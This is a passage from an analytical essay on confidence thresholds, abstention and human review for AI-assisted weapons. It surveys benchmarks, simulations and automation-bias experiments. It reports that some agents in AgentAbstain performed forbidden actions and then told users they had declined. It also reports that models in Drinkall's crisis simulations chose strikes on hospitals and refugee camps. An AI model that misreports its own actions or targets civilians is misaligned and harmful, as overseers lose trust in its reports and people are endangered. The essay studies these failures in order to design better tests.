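|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Across all eight models, removing the right answer increased abstention by only about five percentage points. The change was statistically significant for only Astra and Fable 5.1. Even Astra's abstentions were weak evidence that the right answer was missing. If it is missing half the time, an abstention raises that probability from 50 to 54 percent.

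Some of the abstentions that Wilcox and colleagues count as false may have been sensible, because abstaining is reasonable in both cases when a model lacks the answer. Astra was also the most accurate model when it did answer. No Arctic expert checked the questions, so some of the answers treated as correct may be wrong.

A weapon also has to stop itself from acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving 17 models software tools and 263 pairs of tasks, such as changing a travel booking. The two tasks in each pair differed in a single detail, and the model was supposed to carry out one and decline or query the other. It succeeded on a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so a model that always acted or always declined would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5 percent of the pairs.

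Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average success rate of 28 percent and no model above 40 percent. This category is the closest match to a system that receives both A's image and B's image of the boat. The models were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

When a problem emerged only during a task, 74 percent of the failures came after the model had received the information that should have stopped it. In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those that called for restraint, the model performed the forbidden action or delivered the forbidden content and then told the user it had declined. Testers of a military system would therefore need to check what the system did as well as what it reported.

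### Whether stated confidence carries information

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and measured their stated confidence with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A confidence of 0.93 incurs a penalty of 0.005 if the answer is right and 0.865 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. A model's stated confidence can therefore be useful, but high accuracy or a recent release does not guarantee that it is.

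*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying a young author's answer. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence also differed consistently between models. The task was very narrow, but the finding matters for allies who compare scores. If ship A reports a confidence of 0.93 and ship B reports 0.70, the gap might reflect only that A's software tends to produce higher numbers.

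*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed developers' technical reports on every major frontier model since GPT-4 and found none that measured whether confidence matched correctness, so buyers cannot learn this from those reports. It also describes research in which models lost track of earlier facts during long conversations but remained confident. A language model that helps run a patrol lasting several days could have the same problem.

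### Language models that choose targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises to examine which targets language models would attack. Drinkall tested three models in 30 simulations each, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional nations for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 30 actions, from diplomacy to air strikes. Five were attacks on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were attacks on dual-use targets, such as a power plant.

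| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes | Average dual-use strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The percentages in the first column are high partly because each simulation offered many chances for a violation. Six nations each chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in all, so LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4 percent of the total. That is still a serious failure rate for attacks on hospitals and refugee camps. Dual-use strikes were more common, but they can sometimes be lawful.

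The average number of expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates come from a few historical attacks for each type of target, and Drinkall uses them to compare models rather than to predict deaths.

The simulations do not test how models handle doubt. The action list labelled the targets, so a model that chose "civilian hospital" had not misidentified the target. A hard prohibition like those in Arkin's ethical governor would prevent such a strike, but a higher confidence threshold would not. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and the study has no human players for comparison. The models are older and have no military training, so the rates do not apply to current military systems.

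### Whether people correct the machine or copy it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. People can also trust a machine too little. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 papers on military autonomy, describes operators who accept unjustified decisions and others who constantly override the system.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was correct.

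People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore encourage more reliance than none. These figures include switches from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance rather than error.

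*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

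Training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that. The cadets volunteered, took the survey three years later, and had identified more aircraft correctly in practice (77 percent compared with 52 percent), although the adjusted estimates account for practice scores. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. In this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, though with a real system it would be sensible to give more weight to a thoroughly tested adviser.

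Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, which should be about half of the easier rounds with AI advice. But their totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, match all of those easier rounds. If all of them were counted, a cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

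Their historical example of rejected advice, in which Aegis correctly identified the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, also contradicts the Navy's inquiry.

Even the cadets' error rate would change when a system should ask for help. The earlier example assumed a penalty of 1 for asking and an officer who makes each kind of error 5 percent of the time. Asking is then better than holding fire when the probability that the boat is hostile is above 0.39. If the officer approves fire on harmless boats at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, that threshold rises to about 0.50. At the civilians' rate of 18.2 percent, it rises to about 0.67, and asking about B's boat at 0.70 would barely be worthwhile.

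The experiment may understate automation bias because about half of its advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people make more errors from automation bias when the automation is consistently very accurate. The experiment also could not measure cases in which an operator does nothing because the machine raised no alert.

### Short deadlines, bare summaries and queues

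Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds hid more of the aircraft, and people in those rounds were 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice and 4.1 points more likely after human advice. The experiment cannot show how much of this came from time pressure, because the time limit changed along with how much of the aircraft was hidden. The harder rounds also came last, when people may have been tired.

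Participants could at least see the aircraft. If an officer sees only a score and approves everything above 0.90, the ship fires at the same boats as it would have without the officer, but later. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that displays work best when they make people check the machine's output independently, and that overly simple explanations can increase misplaced trust. For example, a display could show that B's system disagrees.

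Armed forces also want fewer people to handle more targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, performed about as well with only 20 people as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 support staff. The comparison does not show how carefully anyone reviewed each target, but one distracted reviewer in a team of 20 affects a much larger share of the work than one among 2,000.

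Human review can fail suddenly when many systems become unsure at once, even if the reviewers make no unusual errors. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo said that its driverless taxis normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to check. So many cars sent requests that they piled up, some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

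Fog or jamming could do the same to a fleet. Suppose an officer needs 10 seconds to answer each request and can therefore handle six a minute. Four evenly spaced requests a minute cause no delay. If fog raises the number to 12, the queue grows by six every minute. After 90 seconds, a new request has to wait another 90 seconds before the officer looks at it. In the earlier example of a boat first detected at 3,000 metres, that wait would use up 90 of the 100 seconds available.

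A second officer would clear this queue, but only if the navy had staffed for the surge rather than the average workload. Sorting requests by deadline would help the most urgent ones and delay the rest. A cap on requests, as in AULA, limits the demands on the officer's attention, but systems that get no answer then follow their default.

### How the evidence affects each position

The main difficulty for supporters of restraint is that a restraint default does not prevent mistakes the machine is confident about. The evidence better supports the ICRC's proposed limits on where weapons operate and what they may attack, because those limits do not depend on the machine's confidence score. The ICRC's demand for human judgement is harder to meet, since a person without independent information or time may repeat the machine's error.

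If the threshold changes with the stakes, scores must be reliable over a wider range. Suppose the threshold falls to 0.75 because a suspected rocket launcher threatens a convoy, and the system gives the vehicle a score of 0.80. If only 65 percent of vehicles with that score are really launchers, the system will fire even though the true probability is below the threshold. Schmitt and Thurnher's approach therefore needs a separate calibration test at each threshold commanders may use.

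The coalition restraint rule can benefit from one ally's doubt, even when the scores are imperfect, if that ally's system detects something the others miss. If B's software just scores everything lower, B will often stop its partners without making them more accurate. Each hold may also give an officer another request to handle.

Majority voting depends only on whether each estimate passes its threshold, but pooling evidence by multiplying odds makes overconfidence much worse. For the three ships, multiplying odds gave 0.998, which leaves a 0.2 percent chance that the boat is harmless. If the true frequencies behind their scores are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80, the right answer is 0.96, and the chance that the boat is harmless is about 4 percent. A joint commander could avoid that error only with evidence beyond the three scores.

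### Tests that would make a threshold credible

A navy could begin by withholding entire places, seasons and types of boat from training, then measuring how often boats that score above the threshold are actually hostile in each. Randomly withholding images from the same harbour would be a much easier test for the system to pass. The results need to cover the scores at which the system would fire.

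Paired tests would show whether the system responds to the evidence that matters. Testers could stage the same boat approach twice, once with a weapon visible on deck and once with a fishing rod, or once with two sensors agreeing and once with them conflicting. As in *AgentAbstain*, the system should pass only if it gets both versions right. A separate team should get many attempts to fool it with decoys, because a real opponent would. Testers should judge the results from the record of commands to the weapon, not from the system's own report of what it did.

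The navy should test the officers who will supervise the system by having them use it with the real display and deadlines. Testers should plant errors after long periods in which the machine is right. If officers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, the 95 percent margin of error is about six percentage points. The navy should also count how many correct recommendations the officers reject, and compare the performance of officers using the machine with that of the machine alone and of officers without its advice.

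Some trials should trigger requests from every vessel at once and cut part of the communications network. The navy can then measure how many answers arrive in time and see what the systems do when one doesn't. It would have to repeat the relevant tests after a software update or a move to different waters, because either can change what a score of 0.90 means.
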